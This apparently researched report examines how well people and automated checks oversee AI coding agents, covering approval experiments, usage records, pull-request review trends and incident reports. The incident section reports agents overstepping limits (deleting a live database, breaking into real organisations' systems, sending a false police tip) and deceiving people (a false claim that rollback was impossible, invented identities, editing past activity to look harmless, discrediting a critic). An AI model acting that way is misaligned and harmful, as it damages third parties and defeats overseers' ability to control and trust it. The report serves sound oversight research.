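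| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A company that ran a command only if both the person and the automated check allowed it would have stopped 943 of the dangerous commands: 137 that both caught, 800 that only the check caught, and 6 that only the person caught. The person alone caught 143 and the check alone caught 937, so adding the person to the check raises the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

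The testers contributed so little partly because they tended to miss the same commands as the check. They stopped 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked (137 of 937) but 5.2% of those it allowed (6 of 116). If what they caught had been unrelated to what the check caught, they would have stopped about 16 of those 116. Some commands were presumably hard for both to recognise as dangerous.

The calculation assumes that the person reads every prompt, as the testers did. A person who saw only the commands the check had let through might be less tired. If they stopped 17% of those 116, roughly the rate Anthropic found early in a session, the total would rise to about 957, or 91%. Ana, the invented reviewer who stops 80% of dangerous requests, would catch 93 of the 116 if the check's misses were no harder for her than other commands, and she and the check would together stop 98%. The low value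 of human approval in this test is specific to these testers and this prompt, and a careful engineer reviewing a database migration may add far more.

### What the test leaves open

The testers had nothing of their own to lose, whereas a developer who sees a command that would delete their own unsaved work has a strong reason to stop it, and is more likely to recognise the name of the live database. But people may also be more careful when they are being evaluated, and it isn't clear which effect is larger. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices were more likely than others to approve actions without close review, so awareness of real risks may help less than expected.

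Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment measures the group's catch rate but shows almost nothing about any individual's. The 13.6% could mean that everyone stops about one command in seven, or that one person in seven stops nearly all of them and the rest stop none. In the second case, a company could send its permission prompts to its few good reviewers, which wouldn't help in the first. Anthropic also doesn't say how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, the 110 that got past both the person and the check might mostly be the same command.

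The biggest gap in the experiment is that Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the automated check stopped. A check that blocked every command would have scored 1,053 out of 1,053 in this test but would have been unusable. A company therefore needs to know the check's false-alarm rate as well as the 89% result before it replaces its reviewers, and that rate has to come from the check's record in real use.

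Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the result in the announcement that made the automated check the default. The check is designed to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, so the test favoured it if most of the planted commands were of those kinds. But the check stopped 794 more commands than the testers did, a gap probably too large for the choice of commands to explain. That choice also wouldn't excuse the testers, since destructive commands are the ones people most need to stop at a permission prompt.

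### A decline after fifty prompts

The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's catch rate stayed about the same. Habituation is the natural explanation, and other research on repeated warnings supports it.

However, each person saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start, or may have had different tasks. As a hypothetical example, if careful testers stop 32% of dangerous commands and careless ones stop 2%, however many prompts they have answered, an early group split evenly between the two would stop 17%. If careless testers also click through prompts more quickly, they might make up nine-tenths of the late group, which would then stop 5% even though nobody's attention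 had changed.

A mixture that extreme is not very likely, so some habituation probably did occur. Researchers could measure it properly by randomizing when each person sees the dangerous command, or by planting several in every session. But habituation over the session can't be the main reason for the misses, because even the people who had seen the fewest prompts approved about 83% of the dangerous commands.

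People can do much better than this at a permission prompt. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people without professional software backgrounds. Each supervised a simulated day in which an agent attempted 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on every action individually stopped about 60% of those seven while allowing most of the required actions.

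Several differences from Anthropic's test could explain the higher rate. Yan's participants judged practice examples first, and the prompts described each action in plain language. Unwanted actions were also common, at seven in 18, whereas Anthropic's testers encountered only one dangerous command in a whole session. The two catch rates also measure slightly different things. A participant who approved an unrequested purchase may have been happy with it, but few people would willingly accept the loss of a database.

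Yan's results also qualify what Anthropic's test suggests, because they show that automated review does not always beat a person and that fewer prompts do not guarantee closer attention. In a group where a model reviewed the actions automatically, the catch rate was about 54%. Another group set standing rules in advance and mostly chose to be asked each time. They saw 11 prompts on average instead of 18 but stopped only 40% of the unwanted actions, though the groups differed in other ways too.

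### Which results isolate automation bias

Anthropic's test shows that people let dangerous commands through, but not why. Some testers may not have known what the command did. Others may have recognised it but assumed it could do no harm in a test environment. A fair test of automation bias would present the same command to some testers as a colleague's request, and ask others to sort a list of commands into safe and dangerous. If 90% of people sorted the commands correctly but 14% stopped them at the prompt, ignorance could not explain the gap. If testers also let the colleague's command through 86% of the time, trust in machines could not explain it either.

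The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues has the same limitation, though it shows much more about what people did before they missed a defect. The part of Kaufman and Murali's experiment that used comments comes closer, because it compares the same kind of judgement with and without an AI's explanation. This isolates the effect of the explanation, which neither helped nor hurt on average. It can't isolate the effect of trusting an AI, because nobody saw the same comments under a human name.

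*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises an experiment in which some expert developers reviewed code with the help of an AI's review and others worked alone. The AI reviews drew the developers' attention to different places and helped them find more minor problems, but those developers did not find more serious problems, save time or feel more confident. If the AI reviews had caused omission errors, the developers who used them should have found fewer serious problems than those working alone, but the summary mentions no such drop.

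*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) makes the cleanest comparison, varying only the code's supposed author. In the study, 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but some passages were labelled as the work of a fictional AI tool. Each passage had the label for some participants and not for others. An eye tracker recorded how long participants looked at each passage and how far their eyes jumped between points, since short jumps suggest close reading and long ones suggest skimming.

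The jumps were about the same length with and without the label, but participants looked at the labelled code for longer, by up to 60% for the more complex passages. Automation bias should make reviewers spend less time looking. This is the best evidence so far that an AI label alone does not make professional reviewers careless with code, and it is consistent with the interviewed developer's claim to be stricter with agents than with people.

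However, part of the extra time may have come from the label itself, which highlighted the passage and included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Fourteen of the participants used the prompt in their review, and comparing code with a prompt naturally takes longer. Khojah and colleagues also cite an earlier eye-tracking experiment by Bertram and co-workers, in which reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when they believed a machine had written the code. Those reviewers may have been just as attentive overall, but they would have been less likely to catch a silent defect, because it passes the tests.

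Reviewers who look at code for longer do not necessarily catch more defects. Khojah and colleagues planted defects in all four files, in both labelled and unlabelled passages, but they told participants that they would not assess performance and did not count how many defects anyone found. Repeating the study with the same files and labels, and counting the defects found, would show directly whether reviewers miss more when they think an AI wrote the code.

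## Approval records from deployed coding agents

Companies that run coding agents record what people approve in ordinary work, and public GitHub projects show how people handle agents' pull requests. These records cover far more decisions than any experiment, but they contain no planted errors, so researchers can't use them to calculate what share of errors reviewers catch.

### Prompts, plans and standing permissions

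Users of Claude Code approve nearly every permission prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported an approval rate of 93% in March 2026, and Anthropic reported 97% in August. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, according to the August figures.

The models and the mix of users changed between the two measurements, so the rise from 93% to 97% doesn't necessarily mean that people became less careful. Some changes should have lowered the figure. Users who turn off prompts for routine commands then see only the less routine ones, and users who turn off all prompts drop out of the count, which leaves the more cautious users.

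Anthropic takes the gap between plans and prompts as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. They probably do, but plans also give them more to disagree with. A user may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different library, whereas few people care how an agent lists the files in a folder. If 40% of plans and 3% of commands deserved an objection, someone who read both equally carefully would produce roughly these figures.

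Many users have reduced the number of approval prompts they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command that starts an interpreter such as Python. If these are shares of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they are shares of the users who wrote rules, about 24% of all users have a very broad rule. 62% of users had at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

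A rule that allows Python commands permits much more than it appears to. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which seems routine but runs whatever code the file contains. Under such a rule, the newsletter agent could have put its delete command in a short Python file and run it without prompting the developer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file gave standing permission to a command that starts another copy of the agent with approvals turned off.

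### What an approval rate can show

If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of prompts, only a tenth of a percentage point less than a reviewer who approves everything.

More generally, let p be the share of prompts that are dangerous, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate. Then

approval rate = 1 − pc − (1 − p)f

At an approval rate of 97%, people reject 30 prompts in every 1,000. If only one of the 1,000 is dangerous, at least 29 of the 30 rejections are of harmless commands, whether or not the reviewer catches the dangerous one. The approval rate therefore depends almost entirely on how often people reject harmless commands. Many of those rejections are reasonable, for instance when the agent is working on the wrong file.

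A high approval rate proves that reviewers are missing dangerous prompts only if there are more dangerous prompts than rejected ones. Reviewers catch a dangerous prompt by rejecting it, so if 10% of prompts were dangerous and reviewers approved 97% of all prompts, they could be catching at most 30% of the dangerous ones. The real share of dangerous prompts is probably far lower than 10%. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classified only 0.8% of actions as irreversible in a sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents built on the company's models. Those calls are not the same as Claude Code's prompts, and a model did the classifying. But a reviewer who rejected only the irreversible actions in that sample would still have approved 99.2%.

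An automated reviewer can approve nearly all requests and still catch most violations. OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests it received from the company's own staff, a higher share than Claude Code's users approve, yet it denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. Trębacz and colleagues describe 10,000 typical actions, of which 9,280 run inside a restricted area without review and 720 go to the reviewer, which denies seven. The approval rate is therefore 99.0% if only reviewed requests are counted and 99.93% if all actions are.

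An early version of Anthropic's check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff and 83% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. The 0.4% is a false-alarm rate, which the planted-command test lacked, but it comes from an older version of the check and from one company's staff.

Many users may well be approving actions reflexively, since people stopped only 13.6% of planted commands in the test. Anthropic argues that a 97% approval rate suggests this, but the rate would be much the same if every user were careful.

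Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It had a model grade how serious any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that nobody had explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of the flagged sessions with the automated check.

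This shows that manual approval lets serious harm through in practice, though some of those actions may have run under a standing permission without a prompt. The comparison between the two modes is less reliable because users choose their mode and may keep manual approval for riskier systems, as Anthropic advises. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of sessions with the check (invented figures), the share of all sessions with serious unrequested harm would be 0.063% with manual approval and 0.072% with the check.

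### Do experienced users interrupt instead?

Anthropic's autonomy study supports a more favourable view of people who stop reading prompts. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all of the agent's actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does before it next stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong.

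Some of that rise in interruptions would occur even if users paid no more attention than before, because users who have turned prompts off can no longer object by rejecting one and can only interrupt. The study does not compare the combined totals of rejected prompts and interruptions, so it does not show whether users intervene more overall.

Across all users, people interrupted to supply missing technical context or correct the agent in 32% of cases, and because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In other cases, they already had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. If about a third of experienced users' interruptions were corrections, these users corrected the agent in about 3% of turns.

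The experienced users may also have differed from newer users from the start. The study covers accounts created after 19 September 2025 and was published on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Anthropic acknowledges that such users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025 while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, which looks more like justified trust than closer monitoring.

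Some experienced users clearly still watch their agents work, but watching protects best against slow mistakes, such as spending twenty minutes rewriting the wrong module. A delete command can finish before anyone can interrupt it.

Self-reports suggest that developers read permission prompts selectively. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. But 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If they do, they could catch a reasonable share of bad requests despite a very high approval rate. Their self-reports may be unreliable, though, since the developers who missed planted defects were also confident.

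Even a rejection is hard to interpret. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued with a different approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether that approach respected the refusals. A usage record would show only that several prompts were rejected.

### Rising approval of agents' pull requests

Pull request records let researchers follow the same reviewer over time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews of agent pull requests on popular GitHub projects, made over about seven months of 2025 by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten. They put each reviewer's reviews in order and divided the whole set into tenths by experience.

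In the earliest tenth of reviews, reviewers approved 27.9% of the time and asked for changes 11.2% of the time. In the latest tenth, they approved 42.4% of the time, an increase of 14.5 percentage points, and asked for changes 5.6% of the time. In the remaining reviews, more than half in both cases, they only left comments. Approval rose less between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Among the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest did not change.

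Reviewers also wrote less. Inline comments, which a reviewer attaches to particular lines of code, fell 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and the number of words in them fell 28%.

Yet the median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. That interval includes any time the request sat in a queue or the reviewer was asleep, so the increase doesn't show that people read for longer. Yu and colleagues think that people let agents' requests wait and then spend less time on them, but they had no measure of reading time.

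In January 2025, reviewers in the same projects approved agents' pull requests 30.7% of the time and people's 37.8% of the time. By June, the approval rate for people's pull requests had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agents'. A general drift towards leniency would have raised both rates. However, the comparison covers whole groups of reviewers, because too few individuals had enough reviews of both kinds in both periods. People's pull requests may also have become harder to approve if agents took over the simpler work.

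Yu and colleagues attribute the rise to each reviewer's experience rather than the passage of time, because experience predicted approval better than the date did. But reviewers gain experience as time passes, and with a median of 17 reviews each, it is hard to tell from the data whether reviewers grew used to agents or the agents improved while reviewers were using them.

### Habituation, justified trust or workload

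Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: reviewers may have become habituated, learned that the agents' work was good, or had too much to review. They favour habituation combined with a growing workload, mainly because comments fell as approvals rose. They argue that reviewers with good reason to trust an agent would approve more often but still inspect the code just as closely.

That argument uses comments to measure inspection, but reviewers mostly comment when they find something to say. Better code would therefore get fewer comments even from a reviewer who read every line. Approvals also tend to carry fewer comments than other reviews, so a higher share of approvals would lower the average even if reviewers inspected code just as closely. If approvals always averaged 0.3 comments and other reviews 1.28 (an invented split), the rise in approvals alone would reduce the average from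 1.01 to 0.86, about two-thirds of the actual fall.

Some comments on agents' work give instructions rather than assess it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) classified the comments people left on the same collection of agent pull requests. About 28% gave an agent an instruction, such as to fix a failed check. Fewer comments may therefore partly mean that the agents needed fewer instructions.

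Whether trust was justified depends on the quality of the code, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of that. Other studies looked at what happened after merging, and they disagree:

- *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) compared agents' and people's pull requests in the same projects. Within 30 days, a likely fix followed 22.9% of agents' merged pull requests and a confirmed fix followed 4.5%. The odds were 1.41 and 1.62 times those for people's, which implies roughly 17% and 3% for people.
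- In one company, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that authors opened a fix within a week 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-labelled pull requests. They also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often, so they seem to have been busier in general and not especially busy fixing things.
- *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) counted how often projects reversed a merged change within 90 days. They reversed Codex's changes about half as often as people's and Devin's about 1.3 times as often. Three other agents did not differ from people.
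- *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bugs back to the changes that introduced them. It found no sign that agents' pull requests were riskier than people's, and suggests that a decline over time may reflect better agents.

In Yu and colleagues' later period, approval rates for Copilot, Devin, Codex and Cursor were all between about 37% and 38%. Reviewers who adjusted their trust to quality should have treated the agents differently. Copilot's rate had risen by 9.1 points and Codex's by only 1.8, although Codex had the better record on reversals. This is evidence against finely adjusted trust, but not very strong evidence. Only 51 of the reviewers had reviewed enough of Codex's work, and projects can reverse only changes they have merged, so the reversal figures may leave out the worst changes.

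A heavier workload explains the longer waits better than either alternative. It is harder to reconcile with the falling approval rate for people's code, since overloaded reviewers might be expected to approve everything. But reviewers may reserve their limited attention for colleagues, who will notice if nobody reads their work.

In a survey of practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 34% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 32% said they stepped back from overseeing an agent after it had performed reliably several times. One interviewee had been concerned about permissions until the requests began to look alike, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another said that with three hours to deliver something, they would test the result and ship it without reading anything. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against software that treats repeated approval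 as a lasting preference.

The rise in approvals of agents' work probably had different causes early and late in the period. Reviewers began by approving agents' work less often than people's, which fits *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), where most of 239 practitioners reported lower initial trust in AI-written pull requests. Some of the early rise may have been a correction of excessive suspicion. By June, reviewers were approving agents' work more readily than people's, which is harder to justify if agents' merged changes needed more fixes. Habituation or workload probably explains part of this later gap.

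### Who reviews an agent's pull request

Yu and colleagues could study only pull requests that somebody reviewed. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) also examined how many pull requests get reviewed, and by whom, in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. They collected the pull requests of 2,860 public projects with both agent and human authors. No review comments were left on 50.2% of the agents' pull requests, compared with 37.9% of people's. The table shows who took part in reviewing merged pull requests, averaged across projects.

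| People who took part in the review | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who started the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Whether agents' pull requests get more independent review than people's depends on who counts as the author. If the agent is the author, the person who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer, and 65.5% of agents' pull requests had one, compared with 48.0% of people's. If the agent is treated as a tool, that person is reviewing their own work, and the share for agents' pull requests falls to 25.4%.

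The person who started the agent did not write the code and can read it with fresh eyes, but they did write the request, so they may also forget to check whatever they forgot to ask for. In the newsletter example, a developer who didn't think of the shop's oldest customers when giving the task is unlikely to think of them when reading the filter. When the concern is catching that kind of mistake, the 25.4% is the better figure. The distinction matters for any rule that requires a second person's approval. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida, 2026), which covers 25,264 agent pull requests from May to July 2025, also found that review by one person predominated.

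The averages in the table don't show a large change over time. The share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the rate of about 14% for people's pull requests. The median time to merge an agent's pull request rose from about 20 minutes to between two and three hours. Agarwal and colleagues note that this is the opposite of the declining scrutiny that Yu and colleagues found. Both trends could be real. Yu and colleagues' data end in July 2025, around the time the share without review began to fall. And if a project starts reviewing all of its agents' work with the same number of people, each pull request is likely to get less attention.

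Projects also seem to choose which work to leave unreviewed. They merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without human review, but only 25% of their bug fixes. For people's pull requests, the share merged without review ranged only from 8% to 14% across types of change. Reviewers who rely on passing tests need somebody to have checked those tests, even though skipping that check looks like a sensible way to save time.

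The choice of projects can also reverse the result. Duma and colleagues found that 61.4% of 33,596 agent pull requests received no review of any kind. In projects that also had human-written pull requests for comparison, 28.9% of agent pull requests and 34.5% of human ones received no review. Many of the reviews came from software alone. At least one person took part in reviewing about 30% of the ag
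pull requests and 31% of the human ones.

Code written by agents may take people more work to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers looked more closely or that the agent needed more attempts to get the change right.

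## Incident reports: what people caught, missed or found late

Usage records cover thousands of decisions but rarely show which ones were mistakes. Incident reports start from an action that went wrong, so they can show what people could have seen beforehand and when someone noticed. In some incidents the agent acted without asking anyone, in others it asked and a person approved, and in others the action was logged but nobody read the log. Only a wrong approval can be a case of automation bias, because people who never saw a request or a log could not have trusted it too much.

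### A deletion without a prompt

The best-known case dates from July 2025. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, had spent more than a week building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent not to change anything without his permission. According to his posts on X, it ran a database command anyway and deleted live records on more than 1,200 executives.

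Lemkin had no chance to stop the command, so how carefully he reviewed the agent's actions and how much he trusted it made no difference. His instruction was only text in a conversation, and the software did not enforce it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced two changes that do not depend on users paying more attention. The company would separate test databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could only plan.

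Lemkin did have to decide whether to believe the agent afterwards, when it told him that a rollback could not restore the data. He tried one anyway, and it worked. If he had taken the agent's word, he would have made a serious commission error about a claim he could easily test. Outsiders know the case mainly through his posts, which include the agent's explanation of why it ran the command. That explanation is much weaker evidence than the missing records and the successful rollback.

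### A maintainer who refused

In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was running cybersecurity tests with access to the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent sent a harmful pull request to a public software project on GitHub, and the project's maintainer rejected it.

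The maintainer could see the proposed code and the discussion about it, in which the agent used invented identities to press for approval. A member of the public, whom SC World names as Sinan Can Demir, was suspicious of the code and opened it in an isolated environment. SC World reports that he warned the maintainer. The agent then tried to discredit him from another account. Demir's warning reached the maintainer while the agent was still running, so he probably recognised the code as harmful before AISI knew it existed.

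AISI noticed these actions on the morning of 28 July, up to three days after the first one, when its security monitoring flagged unusual network traffic. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes, quickly found the pull request, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They then reviewed all 122 runs using automated scanning and expert reading, and catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions. AISI had its own transcripts of the runs, which were more reliable than the public discussion on GitHub, where the agent had edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

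This is a real catch, and it resembles the successful ones in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, where people who found a defect had usually produced some evidence of it first. But it is weak evidence about automation bias, because the agent was posing as several people and the maintainer may not have known that a machine had written the code. AISI credits human judgement and caution about AI-generated code, but adds that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

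At AISI, nobody had approved each of the agent's actions. The institute had decided in advance to allow internet access and had no monitoring built to watch these tests as they ran. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. This could be called complacency about a policy, and it would have had the same effect however attentive individual staff were.

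### An approval that seemed logical

Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course platform DataTalks.Club, published an account in March 2026 of a failure he could have stopped. He was setting up a new website with Claude Code and Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud servers and databases and keeps a file listing what it manages. He had changed computers and the file was missing, so Terraform began to duplicate what already existed. He asked Claude Code to remove the duplicates and also gave it the old file.

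The agent proposed using Terraform to destroy the resources, saying this would be cleaner than deleting them one at a time. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it go ahead. But the old file described the live course platform, so the command destroyed that platform, including a database with about two and a half years of students' work and the database's automatic backups. He noticed soon afterwards because the site was down. Amazon, which hosted the site, still had a copy of the database and restored it about a day later.

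Grigorev's case is the best candidate for automation bias among these incidents. Terraform can list everything it is about to destroy, and that list would have included the live database, so the evidence was available to someone in his role. He also blamed himself for relying too heavily on the agent.

Other explanations are hard to exclude, though. The agent's reason was one that is usually sound, since Terraform is normally the right tool for removing what Terraform created, and Grigorev might well have accepted it from a colleague. Haste may also have contributed, and so may the confusion over which file was current, which began before the agent proposed anything. Earlier, Grigorev had overruled the agent's advice to keep the new website separate from the existing platform, because combining them saved a little money. Had he followed that advice, the destroy command could not have reached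 the course platform. By the usual definitions, he under-relied on the agent first and over-relied on it later, which doesn't look much like a general tendency to trust machines.

His account is useful because it records the agent's stated reason and his reaction to it. A log that recorded only "approved" would not show whether the reviewer had found the proposal convincing or had never read it.

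### Records that nobody read

On 18 July 2026, at about 11:30 p.m., Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about a real unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. It was in an automated test that required it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's report, the instructions forbade the model to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The tip included the words "I recall seeing someone matching the description", although the page contained no description.

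Two organisations, including the police, now had a record of the tip. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police website's system had stored the tip but marked it as spam and never forwarded it. The system correctly filtered out a false lead, but this also meant that no detective saw the tip and asked where it had come from.

The other record was in Anthropic's own test logs. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip there on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic called them 81 days after the tip, and 72 of those days passed before anyone at the company noticed it.

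The agent submitted the tip without asking for approval, and nobody noticed because nobody read the log closely enough, or at all. Someone reading it might still have missed the tip, because the model chose a task, filled in the form and submitted it, which would have looked like a successful run. A search for error messages would probably have found nothing, but a list of every form the model had submitted to outside websites would have shown the tip immediately. To see that the tip was false, a reader would also have needed the page as the model saw it, which is one reason to store more than the commands.

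The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, models got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee, or used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic judged that the cases it identified had "minimal real-world impact". It has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

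More serious incidents had also gone unnoticed in Anthropic's logs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access and believed this itself, but a misunderstanding with the partner that built the tests had left the connection open. The earliest incident was in April. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts two days later and had identified all three incidents by the following day.

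The evidence had been available for about three months and took about a day to find once somebody looked. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything either. Anthropic acknowledges that it and its partner could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that watching the logs in real time would have helped. The people running the tests had trusted a configuration too much, which is a different mistake from trusting an agent's account of its work.

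The review covered 141,006 runs. At ten minutes each, one person would have needed nearly 12 years of full-time work to read them all by hand, so Anthropic relied on an AI agent to search them. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, and found a fourth incident, from January.

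| Incident | When it happened | When the agent's operator noticed | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's cybersecurity tests | 25–28 July | 28 July | An alert about unusual network traffic |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | Anthropic's own test logs |
| Three incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | April at the earliest | 23–24 July | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
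| Fourth incident in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | January | August | Preparation for an outside review |

On a literal reading, the delay in finding the fourth incident is partly an omission error by the staff who relied on that search. Anthropic had sensible reasons to use the agent, since there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The delay would count as automation bias by Jovchevski and colleagues' test only if staff had evidence within reach that the search was incomplete, such as a list of tests to compare with the agent's selection, and gave it too little weight.

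### Missing rates and undiscovered errors

Grigorev's mistake looks obvious to anyone who already knows what was in the old file. People who write incident reports know the outcome, so the one relevant line may stand out more to them than it did at the time, and they can easily overestimate how noticeable the evidence was. An experiment can avoid this by showing the same screen to people who don't know the outcome.

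Incident reports also leave out most successful reviews. Suppose that agents ask to run 100 commands that would each destroy a live database, and reviewers stop 80 of them. The other 20 might lead to public reports, but the 80 refusals would rarely be reported. If reviewers stopped none, there might be 100 reports instead of 20, but each would still describe a person who approved a disastrous command, so readers couldn't calculate the catch rate from them. The public knows about the maintainer's refusal mainly because AISI was investigating its own agent.

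Even an incident report that gives the total number of runs may not measure how often human reviewers make mistakes. The three incidents Anthropic first found involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. That is the rate of discovered break-ins in one company's cybersecurity tests, with the usual safeguards switched off. It can't measure reviewer error because nobody was reviewing those runs as they happened.

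Undiscovered errors are even harder to account for. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for Claude to review. Anthropic reported on 9 September that the search had found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Catching four out of four is only partly reassuring, because four incidents are a small test. Even if they were a random sample of all such incidents, the result would be compatible with a true catch rate as low as 40%. They were not a random sample. An earlier search had already found three of them, so they may be easier than average to detect. A search for serious break-ins can also miss other kinds of harm. Anthropic found the false police tip 19 days after publishing the four-out-of-four result.

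## Changes to the review process and the evidence for them

Some changes to the review process are meant to make people review more carefully, and others reduce how much they have to review. Researchers have tested several of these changes, but they have rarely counted how many of an agent's errors people catch.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who forms a view before seeing the AI's answer can compare the two. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this as one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt people at the moment of decision to make them think. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute. A simulated AI made suggestions and explained them, but named the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

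In the first forcing design, participants answered on their own and could change their answer after seeing the AI's. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it. The table shows how well participants identified the ingredient.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
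| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct across all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The first column shows how people did without AI, a baseline that most studies of agents lack. Wrong advice lowered people's accuracy by 41 percentage points on questions they could often answer alone, and the forcing designs recovered 19 of those points. But the designs made almost no difference to accuracy across all questions. Judging by the averages, when the AI was right, people were correct about 67% of the time with a forcing design and 72% without one, so the designs also seem to have led people to reject some good advice.

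The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer making people answer first over a 30-second wait, which is much easier to add to a permission prompt. Buçinca and colleagues also found that people using the designs they liked and trusted more did worse when the AI was wrong. A vendor that chooses its interface by user ratings would probably reject the more effective designs.

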